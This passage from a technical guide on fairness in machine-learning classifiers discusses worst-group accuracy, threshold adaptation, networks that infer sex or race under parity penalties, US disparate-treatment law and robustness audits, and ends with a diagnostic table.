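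| Training | Overall accuracy | Worst cell's accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4 | 61.7 | 22.0 |
| Synthetic faces for all cells | 87.3 | 61.8 | 21.9 |
| Synthetic faces for the worst cell | 85.8 | 68.1 | 12.3 |

Here the worst cell gained 6 points and the gap nearly halved, while overall accuracy fell 1.6 points, which is the pattern to look for in any method.

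In *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2021) also try to minimize the error in the worst cell, but without retraining the model. They prove that unless the best classifier by this measure gives everyone the same answer, at least two cells tie for the highest error, one among the positives and one among the negatives. Minimizing the worst cell's error therefore does not reward a model for simply accepting more people.

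Their simplest method chooses one new threshold for everyone, using only the average and spread of the scores in each cell. On Adult, they report that it reduced the worst cell's error by around 35 to 40% compared with the original network. However, the published formula can choose a poor threshold because it considers only the group whose positives and negatives are hardest to separate. Suppose that group's scores average 0.2 for negatives and 0.6 for positives, the other group's average 0.45 and 0.95, and every cell has a standard deviation of 0.1. The midpoint for the harder group is 0.4, and at that threshold the model wrongly accepts about 69% of the other group's negatives if the scores are normally distributed. Trying every threshold on validation data and keeping the one with the lowest worst-cell error is just as easy and avoids this problem.

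### When the network infers the group

A model can pass all of these checks and still raise a legal problem. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) found that networks trained for demographic parity often treat people differently by sex or race. Engineers often assume that the finished model cannot do this, because a penalty needs the group attribute only in training.

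Researchers trained networks on CelebA with a penalty on the squared parity gap, using 12 values of the penalty weight λ for each of 72 pairs of a label and a sensitive attribute. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to recognise the attribute from its last-layer features. In 71 of the 72 pairs, a larger λ tended to make the attribute easier to recognise, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. For networks that predicted whether a face was "attractive", the linear classifier's accuracy at recognising sex rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

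Under a group balance penalty, the best threshold for each person depends on their likely group, which a network can predict from the photograph.

To test whether the networks used this information, Lohaus and colleagues built a second network with two outputs, a task score and an estimate of the group. They combined these as

task score + a × estimated group + b

and chose a and b to imitate the penalised network. The imitation was about as close as a second copy of the penalised network trained with a new seed. They then swapped each person's estimated group for the typical value of the other sex. For the "attractive" label, this changed up to 30% of decisions, whereas a new seed changed about 7%. For smiling, where the penalty had narrowed the parity gap only from about 15 to 10 points, few decisions changed and the result was unclear.

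Lohaus and colleagues expect parity methods that remove group information from the features to behave differently, at least in the last layer. They did not test penalties on error rates, so their results provide little evidence about those.

### Disparate treatment in American law

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice substantially harms a protected group. A parity penalty is meant to reduce disparate impact. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, forbids different cutoff scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin in employment tests, even as a remedy for past disadvantage. Separate thresholds for each group are therefore hard to defend in hiring, and a penalty is appealing because it seems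 to avoid them.

The appendix to *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* argues that this appeal may be illusory. Inferring someone's race or sex can count as much as being told it, and the paper cites *Hunt v. Cromartie*, in which the plaintiffs showed that location had stood in for race. Courts also accept indirect evidence that similar people systematically received different treatment. If a penalised network makes nearly the same decisions as one with explicit group adjustments, the same evidence could count against both. The argument covers employment, education and housing.

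Legal scholars disagree about when using protected attributes to make an algorithm fairer counts as disparate treatment. Kroll and others think that building fairness into an algorithm's design is safest, and less likely to count as disparate treatment than adjusting scores afterwards. Bent argues that using racial data with a fairness constraint already shows an intent to treat races differently, even if the data are used only in training. Hellman thinks that using a protected attribute when making a decision can sometimes be acceptable, because disparate treatment depends on intent.

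Lohaus and colleagues take a middle position, that the answer depends on the system and its data. They think many penalties that equalise error rates may be lawful. They also describe a possible defence for parity when the labels are biased. In that case, two people with the same score may not be alike, so treating them differently is not necessarily discrimination. They conclude that the law needs reform before parity methods are safe to use in these areas.

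Computer scientists made this legal argument in 2022, and it is not a court ruling, so anyone relying on it should check the current law. According to the paper, the European Union allows more correction of indirect discrimination. The technical test is useful in any country because it shows whether the model's decisions depend on a person's apparent sex or race. When a group is rare, the engineer should compute the linear classifier's accuracy for each group and average the results, because otherwise a classifier that always guessed the larger group would appear accurate.

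### Auditing for changed conditions

All of these checks describe the population in the test set. Ehyaei and colleagues instead calculate the largest gap that could arise if people's features changed slightly. They consider every population within a chosen Wasserstein distance δ of the test data and keep the size of each cell fixed.

The simplest version lets each person's features move by at most δ. Only people that close to the decision boundary can then get a different prediction, so the largest possible gap is

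current gap + share of the worse-served cell just above the boundary + share of the better-served cell just below it

Suppose the model identifies 80% of blond women and 70% of blond men. If 4% of the women are just below the boundary and 6% of the men are just above it, a small change to the model could widen the gap from 10 to 20 points. The 6% figure is uncertain because it represents 11 of the 180 men.

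Ehyaei and colleagues also give a quicker bound, which divides the share of all people who are near the boundary by the smaller cell's share. They take this to mean that a small minority makes such a guarantee much harder to achieve. The bound is useless for blond men, who are 0.9% of the test set, because if 1% of all people are near the boundary, it adds 111 points to a gap that cannot exceed 100.

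Rarity matters more directly if the limit applies to the average movement over everyone. Blond men are such a small share of the data that, if only they moved, they could move about 111 times as far as if everyone moved equally. The worst case will then usually involve this rare cell. The warning is reasonable because a change that affects only a small group barely shows up in the data as a whole.

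Ehyaei and colleagues compared this worst-case gap, calculated from 1,000 people in the credit data, with the gap in the full dataset. The worst-case gap was usually larger over 10,000 trials, as a safe estimate should be. They also prove that it is larger with high probability when the sample is large enough.

The audit assumes that the recorded labels and groups are correct, and it does not cover changes in base rates or in the mix of groups. It also needs a meaningful measure of how similar two people are. Such a measure is plausible for income and debt, but a small change in pixel values is not much like a move to a new scanner. For images, a few hundred labelled examples of the rarest combination of group and class from the new hospital would be more convincing than any calculated bound.

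### What to check next

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is near zero in training but large on new people | The network memorised the rare cell | Retrain only the last layer and measure again |
| The gap narrows but true positive rates fall in every group | Levelling down, or λ is too large | Compare with randomly rejecting people at the same accuracy |
| The parity gap closes but the smaller group's errors rise | Pull towards the larger group's base rate | Compare each group's positive rate with its own base rate |
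| The gap changes sign between runs | Too few test examples, or unstable training | Count the rarest cell, then repeat with more seeds |
| Sex or race becomes easier to recognise from the features | The network applies different thresholds to different groups | Swap the inferred group and count changed decisions |
| The gap returns at a new site | Features or base rates have changed | Label a sample from every cell at that site |
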